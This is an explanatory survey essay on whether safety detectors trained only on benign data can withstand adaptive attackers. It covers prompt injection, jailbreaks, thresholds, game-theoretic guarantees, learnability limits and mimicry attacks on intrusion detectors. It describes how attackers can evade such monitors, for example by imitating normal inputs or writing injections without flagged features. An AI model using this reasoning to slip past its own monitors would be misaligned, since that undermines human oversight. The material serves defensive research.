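# Can safety detectors trained only on benign data withstand adaptive attackers?

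## What benign-only training means and what an adaptive attacker knows

A safety detector is a program that examines the inputs to an AI system, or the activity inside it, and flags whatever looks like an attack. Developers usually build one by training a classifier to tell attacks from ordinary inputs. In benign-only training, they leave out the attacks, and the detector learns either what normal data looks like or a harmless task whose signal an attack should also trigger. Such detectors often do well on attacks designed without knowledge of them. It is harder to determine how well they do against an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and how it was trained, and many published tests don't answer that question.

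The method is used for four detection problems. One is prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in the data an AI system reads to make the system do something its user did not ask for. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email agent that starts summarising a user's messages and finds in one of them an order to send the user's password to an outsider.

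A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. For example, a user who wants a phishing email might ask for it as dialogue in a play about a con artist. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) split such a prompt into an exploit (the wrapping) and a payload (the harmful request inside), and the exploits they study work with many payloads. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) distinguish jailbreaks, where the problem is what the instruction asks for, from injections, where the problem is its source. Even a harmless instruction counts as an attack if it arrives in a retrieved document and the model obeys it.

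A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a trigger is present. For example, a backdoored road-sign classifier might read every sign correctly until someone puts a small yellow sticker on a stop sign, which it then reports as a speed limit. Out-of-distribution inputs are unlike anything in the training data, such as a chest X-ray given to a classifier for cats and dogs. The classifier will probably answer "cat" or "dog" anyway. These inputs can occur without an attacker, but an attacker can also produce them on purpose.

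### Scores, thresholds and rare attacks

Most detectors assign each input x a number s(x), called an anomaly score when it measures how much x differs from normal data. The builder picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of attacks that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that are flagged.

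Setting the threshold takes no attack examples at all. The builder chooses a false-positive budget α, scores a calibration set C of benign inputs, and uses the rule that Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write out:

threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of { s(x) : x in C }

With α = 0.01 and a thousand calibration inputs, about ten inputs score above the threshold. But this budget holds only for traffic that resembles C. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% budget on a curated set of instructions, then applied them to real users' chatbot prompts from the WildChat collection. The false positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. The curated instructions did not represent real use, which is a problem for any method that relies on learning what normal data looks like.

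Papers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks at the threshold used in practice. For GradSafe, a detector that reads signals inside the model, Tehabsim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.957 on one family of jailbreaks against Llama-2. It caught 81% of that family when allowed to flag 5% of benign inputs, but none when allowed to flag only 1%. The prompts in this family share one underlying request, so their scores probably cluster and cross the threshold together. Averaged over twelve families, no detector that reads model internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks at the 1% limit, although average AUROC reached 0.962.

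A 1% limit on false positives is, if anything, too loose, because attacks are rare. Suppose a million inputs pass through a system and 100 of them are attacks. A detector with 90% recall catches 90. At a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign inputs, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% with the same recall still leaves about eleven false alarms for every attack caught. Accuracy hides this problem, because a detector that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

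By the same arithmetic, if an attacker pushes recall from 90% down to 10%, the total number of alarms falls only from 10,089 to 10,009, so nobody watching the alarm count would notice.

### Three things that go by the name "benign-only"

The strictest version of benign-only training fits a model only to normal data, producing a one-class detector that flags whatever departs from that data. This works only if attacks look unusual and most unusual inputs are attacks. The second condition fails whenever users take up a new topic, which raises the false positive rate.

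A looser version of benign-only training adds harmful requests that aren't disguised by a jailbreak. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build the Manifold Trajectory Kinetics detector from 800 benign prompts and 800 openly harmful ones. Their phrase for this, "zero jailbreak training data", is more exact than "benign-only". The approach relies on harmful requests remaining recognisable when a jailbreak disguises them.

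Some detectors are trained on a proxy task, a harmless task whose signal should also reveal attacks. CommandSans learns from ordinary instruction data to mark words that give orders to an AI, so it also catches injections, which contain such orders. Abdelnabi and colleagues insert harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, into passages of text and train a probe to tell the altered passages from clean ones. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each layer. They deliberately leave out jailbreaks and malicious instructions, but their training examples still have the structure of an injection, with a foreign task in the middle of a document. This gives the probe much more information about attacks than a one-class detector gets, a difference that is lost when a comparison labels both "no attack data".

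These differences change what an attacker has to do. An attack on a one-class detector has to look ordinary. If the builder has added plain harmful requests, the attack also has to avoid resembling them. An attack on a detector trained with a proxy task has to succeed without producing the signal the detector learned to find, which may be impossible for some attacks.

Developers train detectors without attack examples partly because good ones are hard to get, while benign text takes almost no effort to collect. *CommandSans* argues that real examples of prompt injection are scarce, and that the available ones come largely from hacking competitions and jailbreak collections that look little like the documents and emails an agent handles. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test collection for injection detectors, the two sources drawn from real deployments supply 676 and 126 examples, while the largest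 source supplies 8,423. For two attack subtypes, its builders had to write most examples from templates.

Attack examples also go out of date. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and ordinary chatbot prompts from 2023. Over the next nine months, without retraining, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, even though nobody was targeting it. Retraining a detector every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, cut the share of misses from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Outdated examples are therefore a weak argument for benign-only training as long as attacks change slowly, but a much stronger one when a wholly new kind of attack appears, because the detector mislabels it and self-training fails. An attack designed against a particular detector may well be of that kind.

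### What the attacker knows

An adaptive attacker is anyone who knows all or part of the defence and designs attacks against it. A static test, by contrast, uses attacks written without regard to the detector. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes how such a test leaves out attackers who can learn where the defence works and where it fails by reading each response and revising the next attempt.

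Researchers grade attackers by how much they know, using several sets of terms that correspond only roughly. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) uses zero, limited and perfect knowledge. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses black-box, grey-box and white-box. Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), who present *AlcaTRAz*, a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach the model, distinguish defence-unaware, defence-aware and rule-aware attackers.

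| What the attacker has | What it allows | Usual names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector | Reusing attacks that work on the unprotected model | Zero-knowledge, defence-unaware |
| The training objective and method, without the parameters | Building a stand-in detector and practising on it | Limited-knowledge, grey-box |
| Feedback from the detector, as yes/no decisions or as scores | Revising an attack and keeping the changes that help | Black-box with query access |
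| The full weights | Calculating which changes to an input would lower its score | Perfect-knowledge, white-box |

The two middle rows describe separate kinds of access. An attacker can have scores, know the objective, or both. Scores are far more useful than decisions because they show whether a failed attempt came closer than the last one. Any report of an adaptive test should therefore state which kind of feedback the attacker got and for how many tries.

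Knowing a benign-only detector's objective may help an attacker nearly as much as having its weights. The survey's limited-knowledge attacker lacks the detector's training set, but the benign datasets in this field are mostly public. Das and colleagues trained on two open instruction datasets, and Abdelnabi and colleagues used passages from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset. An attacker who has read a detector's paper can download the same data and train nearly the same detector.

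The assumption that the attacker knows so much follows a rule that the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) adds the practical reason that the structure or source code of many detectors is public and attackers can infer or steal the rest. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) allows a defender to keep some secrets if each is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying the system. A training objective fails the first condition, because replacing it means building another detector. A fixed threshold fails the second if the attacker can send inputs and watch which ones get through.

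Some threat models assume the attacker has less than full knowledge. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that attackers are commonly assumed to know at least the learning algorithm and the features it works on. Even an attacker who knows the whole system may be limited in what they can change. In the threat model of *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the attacker knows every technical detail except secret credentials, but can write only into the data the agent reads, and cannot change the user's request or the model's weights.

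Static tests measure a real threat, because most people who try a jailbreak don't know what detector protects the model, and NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical. Much of the recent work relies on such tests. Reš and colleagues ran 22 types of defence-unaware attack against 33 models, and both Tehabsim and colleagues and Piet and colleagues excluded adaptive attackers. Carlini and colleagues call protection against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence an "absolute bare-minimum". This harsher view looks right for jailbreaks, because once one capable person defeats a detector, everybody else can copy the result. Some of the prompts that Piet and colleagues collected came from a public website where users uploaded jailbreaks and voted for the ones that worked.

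### Evading the detector and still succeeding

The attacker needs an input that passes the detector and also achieves the attacker's aim. Passing alone is easy, since an ordinary question about the weather would do it. The two requirements often conflict, because the features that make an attack work may also make it look unusual. The attack region is the set of inputs that would achieve the aim if they got through, and the attacker has to find one that the detector scores as normal.

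This is why recall alone can mislead in an adaptive test. Zhang and colleagues use a joint measure:

joint evasion rate = attack success rate × (1 − true positive rate)

The attack success rate here counts how often an attack works on the model, whether or not the detector flags it. In a hypothetical example, one attack works 80% of the time and the detector flags 90% of its attempts, for a joint rate of 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. Another works 10% of the time and the detector flags 10% of its attempts, for a joint rate of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. The detector's recall is far higher on the first attack, but about the same amount of harm gets through from each.

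Multiplying the success rate by the evasion rate gives the true joint probability only if success and evasion are independent, and an attacker who trades one for the other makes them dependent. Suppose half the attempts succeed but the detector flags all of them, while the other half evade the detector but accomplish nothing. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, but the true figure is zero. If instead the attempts that succeed are the same ones that evade the detector, the true figure is 50%. It is safer to count the attempts that did both.

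*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which participants adapted their attacks to a defended email assistant. The data records separately whether the assistant retrieved the email, the attack bypassed the defence, the assistant called the tool, the destination and content were correct, and all of these succeeded together. Attacks succeeded at every stage in 0.814% of submissions in the contest's first phase and 0.337% in its second.

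An attack success rate of a third of one percent is a strong defence against a single email, but the rate applies to each attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made a thousand would have about a 97% chance of getting through at least once. The exact figure means little because real attempts are not independent. Skilled participants succeed more often than others, and a system that bans senders after a few alarms limits the number of attempts. Even so, the number of attempts can matter as much as the success rate.

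## What a model of normal data can guarantee against an opponent

Suppose the builder of a one-class detector knows the exact distribution P of normal inputs. No real builder does, but this assumption removes the difficulty of learning from a limited sample, so any remaining weakness comes from the method itself. The standard rule, low-density rejection, ranks all inputs from least to most likely under P and flags them in that order until the flagged inputs make up a share d of normal traffic, where d is the false-positive budget.

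How well low-density rejection works depends on where the attacks fall. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, compare choosing which inputs to flag to making an investment. Flagging an input x adds p(x), its share of normal traffic, to the false positive rate and q(x), its share of attacks, to the fraction of attacks caught. A builder who knew both would first flag the inputs with the highest q(x)/p(x). By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other rule with the same false positive rate catches more attacks. If attacks are spread evenly over all possible inputs, q(x) is the same everywhere, so the inputs rarest in normal traffic have the highest ratios and low-density rejection is the best possible rule.

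An opponent has no reason to spread attacks evenly. El-Yaniv and Nisenson considered intrusion detection, where a system checks whether an account's user behaves like its owner. A capable intruder would watch the owner first and then imitate the most common behaviour, perhaps more consistently than the owner does. In one of their examples, three inputs make up 6%, 9% and 85% of normal use, and the detector can flag at most 10% of normal use, so it can flag the first or the second but not both. Low-density rejection flags the first. If 1% of attacks use the first input, 2% the second and 97% the third, flagging the second would catch twice as many attacks, but still only 2% of the total.

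### A game between a learner and an adversary

El-Yaniv and Nisenson treat the problem as a two-player game. The learner, who builds the detector, moves first and chooses the probability r(x) of rejecting each input x, keeping the average of r over the normal traffic distribution P at or below d. The adversary sees P and r and then picks Q, the distribution of attacks. The learner's payoff is the average of r under Q, which is the share of attacks the detector flags, and the adversary tries to minimize it. The guarantee of a rule r is the share of attacks it flags under the worst Q the adversary could pick.

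In a fixed rule, every r(x) is either 0 or 1, as in any detector that compares a score with a set threshold. If the adversary may choose any Q, a fixed rule guarantees no detection. Because d is less than 1, the rule must accept some normal input, and the adversary can send only that input. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that low-density rejection is optimal among fixed rules when the adversary has enough freedom, but with complete freedom it is optimal only because every fixed rule has a guaranteed detection rate of zero.

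A randomised rule, which can flag an input some of the time, does slightly better. Since r averages at most d over normal traffic, at least one normal input has a rejection probability of d or less, and the adversary will use it. The learner's best strategy is to assign a rejection probability of d to every input that occurs in normal use and to flag all other inputs every time. This detector flags ordinary-looking inputs at random, whatever they contain, so with a 5% false-positive budget it catches 5% of the attacks that use them.

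Hiding the rule, the budget or P from the adversary does not improve the best guarantee, so El-Yaniv and Nisenson restrict what the adversary can send. They require Q to differ from P by at least some amount Λ, for example on a standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(Q‖P) = Σ q(x) log₂( q(x) / p(x) ) ≥ Λ

With Q and P in this order, an adversary who sends only the input x reaches a divergence of log₂(1/p(x)), which is large only if x is rare. The requirement therefore stops the adversary from relying entirely on common inputs. If the order were reversed, the adversary could meet any such requirement by never sending one particular normal input, because that alone would make the divergence infinite.

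Against a rule that takes advantage of this, the adversary needs at most two inputs. One is rare, which satisfies the requirement, and the other is common, so the detector seldom flags it. El-Yaniv and Nisenson show how to compute the learner's best rule with a linear program, a standard optimisation method. In their simulations, with 50 possible inputs and a 5% budget, fixed and randomised rules both did badly when Λ was small. At intermediate values of Λ, the randomised rules missed significantly fewer attacks than the fixed ones.

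Another of their examples shows that the requirement can help the learner very little. Normal use consists of sixteen inputs with probability 0.05 each and one with probability 0.2. The budget is 20% and Λ is 3, so the adversary cannot send only the common input, which would give a divergence of about 2.3. The learner could try to exploit this by using the whole budget on the sixteen rarer inputs, flagging each a quarter of the time. But an adversary can still meet the requirement by sending one of the rarer inputs about 75% of the time and the common one otherwise. The detector then catches about 19% of the attacks, compared with 20% for the biased coin.

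The requirement suits an adversary who cannot observe legitimate users. It fits attackers on language models poorly, because they can download much of the same benign data as the builder. A more dependable restriction on the attacker is that the attack has to work.

### A ceiling for every detector

Whatever Q the attacker chooses, its distance from P limits how well any detector can do. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common. For a detector with rejection probabilities r(x),

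true positive rate − false positive rate = Σ r(x) [ q(x) − p(x) ] ≤ TV(P, Q)

The share of attacks a detector catches, minus its false positive rate, can be no larger than the total variation distance between attacks and normal inputs. A detector reaches this limit when it flags exactly the inputs that are more common among attacks than in normal use. If the distance is 0.2, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 21% of attacks. This limit applies to any detector that judges inputs one at a time, including one built with millions of attack examples.

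The same distance limits AUROC. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives the bound for telling machine-written text from human writing:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A distance of 0.2 therefore caps AUROC at 0.68. The paper also constructs a case in which a detector reaches the cap using only the density of human text, by giving the least likely passages the highest scores. This works because the machine-written text that differs from human writing falls where human text has the lowest density, and an attacker would avoid putting it there.

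The upper limit on a detector's performance rises if it can judge many inputs from one source together. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance between two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. Suppose 50% of a normal user's messages contain a question, compared with 70% of an attacker's. The distance for a single message is 0.2. Over 100 messages, flagging everyone who sends more than 60 that contain a question would catch about 98% of such attackers and about 2% of normal users. Judging messages together helps against spam campaigns, but much less against an attacker who needs only one success, can open new accounts, or pads the attack with ordinary messages.

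A real detector may also fall far short of the ceiling because total variation ignores computing time. Two distributions can be far apart in total variation even though no practical program can distinguish them, which is the idea behind undetectable backdoors.

### What knowing the attack region is worth

Suppose an email assistant receives four types of message in normal use: personal notes (probability 0.5), newsletters (0.3), messages with a list of tasks (0.15), and messages that address the assistant directly (0.05). Only the last two types can carry a working attack, and the detector may flag at most a fraction d = 0.05 of normal messages. Low-density rejection flags the messages that address the assistant directly, so an attacker who knows the rule puts the attack in a list of tasks and always gets through. No other fixed rule does better, because flagging messages with a list of tasks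 would flag 0.15 of normal messages, which exceeds the limit.

Now let the detector flag types three and four with probability 0.25 each. Its false positive rate is 0.25 × (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.05, the same as before, but it catches a quarter of attacks whichever type the attacker uses.

The calculation works for any attack region A. Let P(A) be the share of normal traffic that falls in the region. If P(A) is no larger than d, the detector can flag the whole region and catch every attack. Otherwise it can flag each input in A with probability d/P(A), which uses exactly the budget. No rule can guarantee more. Even if the detector spends the entire budget inside A, its rejection probability there averages only d/P(A) over normal traffic, so some input in A has that probability or less, and the attacker can choose it. The best guarantee is therefore

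guaranteed true positive rate = min( 1, d / P(A) )

The attacker can keep the detector's recall to this figure without knowing the rule, by sending inputs from A in the same proportions as normal users do. Any rule that stays within the false positive budget flags at most d/P(A) of them. In the example, the total variation distance between this attacker's distribution and P is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the total variation ceiling would allow 85% recall at a 5% false positive rate. At that rate, any detector can catch at most 25% of this attacker's inputs, so the ceiling is a poor estimate of performance under a tight budget.

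Catching a quarter of attacks is useful only if an alarm penalises the attacker. Otherwise the attacker keeps resending and needs 1.33 attempts on average to get through. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, include such a penalty in their model. Each attack v earns the attacker a reward R(v), the attacker loses a fixed amount if detected, and the defender loses from false alarms. They find that the defender has to randomise, and can do so simply by drawing a threshold at random and flagging every input whose reward to an attacker would reach it.

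When neither the attacker nor the defender can gain by changing strategy, every attack in use must have the same expected payoff after accounting for detection. If one attack is worth 6 to the attacker, another is worth 4, and detection subtracts 10, the detector must flag the first 20 percentage points more often than the second. The attacker essentially copies the distribution of normal data over the most rewarding inputs. Unlike low-density rejection, which ranks inputs by rarity, the defender in this game ranks them by their value to an attacker.

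The model assumes that the attacker keeps the reward even after detection, as when a malicious app has already made money before a store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that a spam filter doesn't fit this assumption, because the user never sees the blocked message. A filter that blocks a prompt before the language model reads it doesn't fit either. Without the assumption, the argument for ranking inputs by the harm they could do seems likely to hold, but the exact equilibrium would not.

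A benign-only learner does not know A and cannot infer it from P. The learner can guess a region B and spread the budget over it. If B covers all of A, the guarantee is min(1, d/P(B)), so guessing too widely lowers it in proportion. If B leaves out any usable part of A, the guarantee is zero. In the email example, a cautious learner who also includes newsletters has P(B) = 0.5 and catches 10% of attacks instead of 25%. A learner who includes only messages that address the assistant catches none, because the attacker uses a task list.

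A proxy task is one way to guess what attacks must contain. CommandSans assumes that every working injection contains words that give orders to an AI. Its guarantee therefore depends on whether attackers can write a working injection without such words, and on how much ordinary text contains them.

A better representation, meaning a better choice of what the detector measures about each input, can also help. P(A) includes every normal input that the detector can't distinguish from a working attack. If the detector measures only the length of an email, an attacker can write an injection of any common length, so P(A) is close to 1 and the guarantee is close to d. Suppose instead that the detector could measure whether an email tries to redirect the assistant, and that only 0.5% of normal emails do. With a 1% budget, it could flag every such email and catch every attack. So the theory doesn't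 rule out strong benign-only detectors, but the builder has to find a measurement that no working attack can avoid.

### What a sample of normal data cannot reveal

Even exact knowledge of P, the distribution of normal data, does not produce a score that works against every attack. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for essentially any score computed from a single input, some attack distribution differs from P but triggers the detector no more often than normal traffic does. They construct it by keeping the distribution of scores the same and changing how often each input appears among those with the same score. If ten inputs each have probability 0.1, a density score is the same for all ten, so an attacker who sends only the most harmful one gets the same scores as a normal user.

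In practice, builders also have only a sample from P to work with. Learning theorists ask whether one algorithm can succeed across a set of possible situations, each consisting of a normal distribution and an out-of-distribution one. The algorithm sees samples only from the normal distribution. Out-of-distribution detection is learnable for that set if, in every situation, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest its family of classifiers allows as the sample grows.

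*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs for every possible pair of normal and attack distributions, except with a trivial family of classifiers. One reason is that the two distributions can overlap. When an input could be either normal or an attack, the right decision depends on how common attacks are, which can't be learned from benign data. The paper also shows that, for neural-network detectors with a single class of normal data, allowing even one overlapping pair can make the problem unlearnable. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves further impossibility results in a version of the theory adapted to common evaluation metrics.

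Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when normal and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap, under conditions that many families of classifiers meet. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens this result by showing that it holds when the learner can use any classifier and as many samples as the particular situation demands. The paper thereby disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable.

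The counterexample uses classifiers that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. A learner can't tell from a finite sample of normal numbers which one to reject, because the sample also leaves out nearly all the harmless numbers. Rejecting every unseen number causes constant false alarms, but accepting more of them risks accepting the one the attacker uses. If half the test inputs are out-of-distribution, then for every algorithm there is some case where normal and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap, yet its expected error is at least 25%.

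For neural networks and distributions without overlap, Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length meets this condition, but no sample a builder collects will come close to covering all the possible inputs. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^4,699 possible thousand-token prompts.

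Stronger assumptions make guarantees possible. Suppose every out-of-distribution input lies more than a known distance τ from every normal one. Garov and Chaudhuri show that the learner can then accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. This rule never accepts an out-of-distribution input, and its false positive rate falls towards zero as the sample grows. If the normal region also has a known maximum size, the learner can calculate in advance how many samples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri get similar results without a fixed gap if one of the two distributions has a sufficiently smooth density.

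Detectors that measure distance from a language model's normal activations need something like this gap to exist, in whatever space they measure, for every attack that works. An adaptive attacker will look for exceptions. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, and because the tests use "average-case" samples. An attacker who picks the worst case removes the second advantage. Fang and colleagues conclude that builders should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere, which applies even more strongly when an opponent chooses the situation.

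### Density depends on how the builder measures inputs

Low-density rejection also depends on how the input is measured, because the density of a continuous quantity changes with the scale. Suppose the length x of normal messages, in thousands of characters, has density e^(−x). This density is highest near zero, so almost empty messages rank as the most normal. If the builder records the logarithm of the length instead, the density becomes x·e^(−x), which is close to zero for almost empty messages and highest at a thousand characters. Both densities describe the same messages exactly, but low-density rejection accepts an almost empty message on the first scale and flags it on the second.

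Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how far this can go. When inputs are relabelled by an invertible function f, which loses no information, the density changes by a factor that depends on how much f stretches the space at that point:

new density at f(x) = old density at x ÷ local stretching at x

By choosing the relabelling f, one can provably give every input almost any density, including densities that reverse the original ranking. Even if the overall distribution must stay the same, a relabelling in two or more dimensions can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly.

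One of their demonstrations is an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all close to black, with a few white ones that any viewer would call anomalies. The white pixels are rare, but their colour values fall in a range a thousand times narrower than that of the black pixels, so both groups have the same probability density. A perfect density model would flag only some dark grey pixels that a viewer would hardly notice.

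Text is discrete, so the stretching formula doesn't apply to it directly. Le Lan and Dinh argue that the choice of how to divide text into units causes a similar problem, because it affects which inputs count as the same. Activations are continuous, so the formula applies to them in full. A builder's choice of which language model layer to use and how to scale its activations therefore determines which inputs will look rare.

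Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead blame errors in density estimation for the failures that prompted this work. Researchers had found that image models trained to estimate density can give higher values to the wrong images. One model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than the photographs. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue that the distribution of those photographs would never produce a house number, so a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero and detect them all. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest random noise in the images makes every density positive, and that nobody knows in general whether anomalies fall outside the normal distribution.

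For house numbers, the argument from estimation error looks stronger, because noise that turned a photograph of a horse into a house number would be extremely improbable. The argument is less reassuring about attackers. If the density is zero throughout the attack region, then P(A) = 0 and the best guarantee is 1, but the builder still has to locate the edge of the normal region from a finite sample, which Garov and Chaudhuri prove can be impossible without further assumptions. Attacks on language models also resemble normal data more closely than house numbers do. The sentence "forward this message to the accounts team" may be a colleague's ordinary request in one email and an injection in another, and a detector given only the sentence cannot distinguish the two.

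Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also show that when normal and out-of-distribution inputs overlap, a wrong model of normal data can be a better detector than a perfect one. The best wrong model gives each input a density proportional to p(x)/q(x), so its errors contain the information about attacks that P lacks. Le Lan and Dinh recommend adding that information explicitly, by scoring inputs on the ratio of the normal density to a background density that represents anomalies. The stretching factor cancels in this ratio, so relabelling the inputs no longer changes the result.

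Using density alone amounts to choosing a uniform background. El-Yaniv and Nisenson's practical algorithm does this explicitly by generating artificial points uniformly around the training data and training an ordinary classifier to separate the two sets. A builder with a proxy task trains on examples that are more like attacks, such as the trivia questions that Abdelnabi and colleagues insert into passages. This can bring the detector much closer to the real ratio between normal inputs and attacks, but an attacker who knows the background can look for working attacks that resemble it as little as possible.

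## Anomaly detection under attack in networks and image classifiers

Adaptive attackers targeted benign-only detectors in computer security long before anyone used such detectors on language models. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) presented one that monitors a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or starting another program. An attack usually makes a program do something it doesn't normally do, so it should produce unusual sequences of calls.

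The detector first traces the program in normal use. For each call, it records which calls come one place later, two places later and so on, within a short window. When it later monitors the program, it counts the pairs of calls that are missing from this record. In one example, changing one call in a sequence of eight creates 4 mismatches out of a possible 18.

Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent it 112 artificial messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 entries in the record. With a window of six calls, other programs had mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32% against this record, and successful attacks on sendmail had rates of 0.3% to 4.2%. A harmless mistake, a forwarding loop between two accounts, had a mismatch rate of 1.8%. Any threshold low enough to catch the least visible attack would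 have flagged the loop too. The researchers set no threshold and didn't use a busy mail server, so the false positive rate in real use remained unknown.

They also listed attacks they expected to miss. An intruder who logs in with somebody else's password causes no odd behaviour in sendmail, and some attacks steal a file while the program makes only its usual calls.

### Mimicry

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, considered an attacker who knows how such a detector works, knows most of its record of normal behaviour, and can take over a program without making any system calls. An attacker can approximate the record by studying other machines, because the same software behaves similarly on every machine.

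The attack region here is very large because many sequences of calls have the same effect and nearly any call can serve as harmless filler. A mimicry attack is a sequence from this region that the detector accepts as normal.

Wagner and Soto tried this on pH, a successor to the 1996 detector, which they trained on two days of downloads from a file server. pH caught the original version of a published attack, and their search found no variant that pH would accept, because three of the attack's calls never occurred in normal use. But an attacker could do similar damage without those calls, and after a few hours' work Wagner and Soto had a sequence with no mismatches, so lowering the detection threshold would not catch it.

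They checked the sequence against the record of normal behaviour but never ran the finished attack on a protected machine. They tested only one attack on one program, and did not measure how well an outsider could guess the record. The experiment shows that mimicry was possible, but not how often real attackers could have succeeded with it.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson observed that organisations rarely ran anomaly detectors on working networks despite a large research literature, and they attributed this mainly to problems other than evasion. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising activity similar to what it has already seen than at finding something new. Errors are also more serious than in most applications, such as book recommendation, because an analyst has to investigate every false alarm. Ordinary network traffic varies so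 much that unusual events are common, and an alarm shows only that something was unusual, not whether it was an attack. Researchers also had little realistic public data to test on.

Sommer and Paxson thought evasion was a small risk in many settings, since most attackers of the time looked for any vulnerable machine and had no reason to study one site's detector. Wagner and Soto had been more worried, because many attackers run scripts written by others. The script they examined already included steps to escape a common protective measure, and the same steps appeared in many unrelated scripts. Jailbreaks are more like the attacks Wagner and Soto described, because users also copy them from one another.

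### Three ways to score an unfamiliar image

Research on image classifiers produced most of the scores that later detectors adapted. The simplest uses the classifier's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

The detector flags an image if the highest probability is low. This often fails because the probabilities must add up to 1 across the known classes, whatever the image shows. Raw scores of 4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" give a 98% probability of "cat", and so do scores of 14 and 10. A variant, the energy score, instead uses log Σ exp(z_j), where the z_j are the raw scores, and this distinguishes the two cases.

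Feature-distance detectors run the image through the classifier and compare its activations at a late layer with those of the training images. The anomaly score might be the distance to the nearest few training images, or to the average activations of the nearest class. Likelihood detectors fit a generative model to the training images and use it to estimate the density of each new image. Researchers have also tried functional attribution, a backdoor-detection method, on out-of-distribution images.

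None of these scores needs examples of outliers, though builders often use some to choose settings. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) describes how to choose settings without them. Using a standard classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it reports AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.95 on five sets of outliers for ReAct, a method that limits unusually large activations. A nearest-neighbour detector, which scores images by feature distance, reached 0.95 on pictures of textures with settings tuned on random noise. On the hardest set, chosen to resemble ImageNet's own categories, it reached only 0.55, which is close to guessing, even though nobody had altered any of the images to evade detection.

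### Why unfamiliar images can get higher likelihoods

Likelihood should be the most principled of the three scores, since it estimates density, which low-density rejection requires. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value. Lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

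| Images given to the CIFAR-10 model | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 3.386 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| A plain image of one colour | 0.589 |

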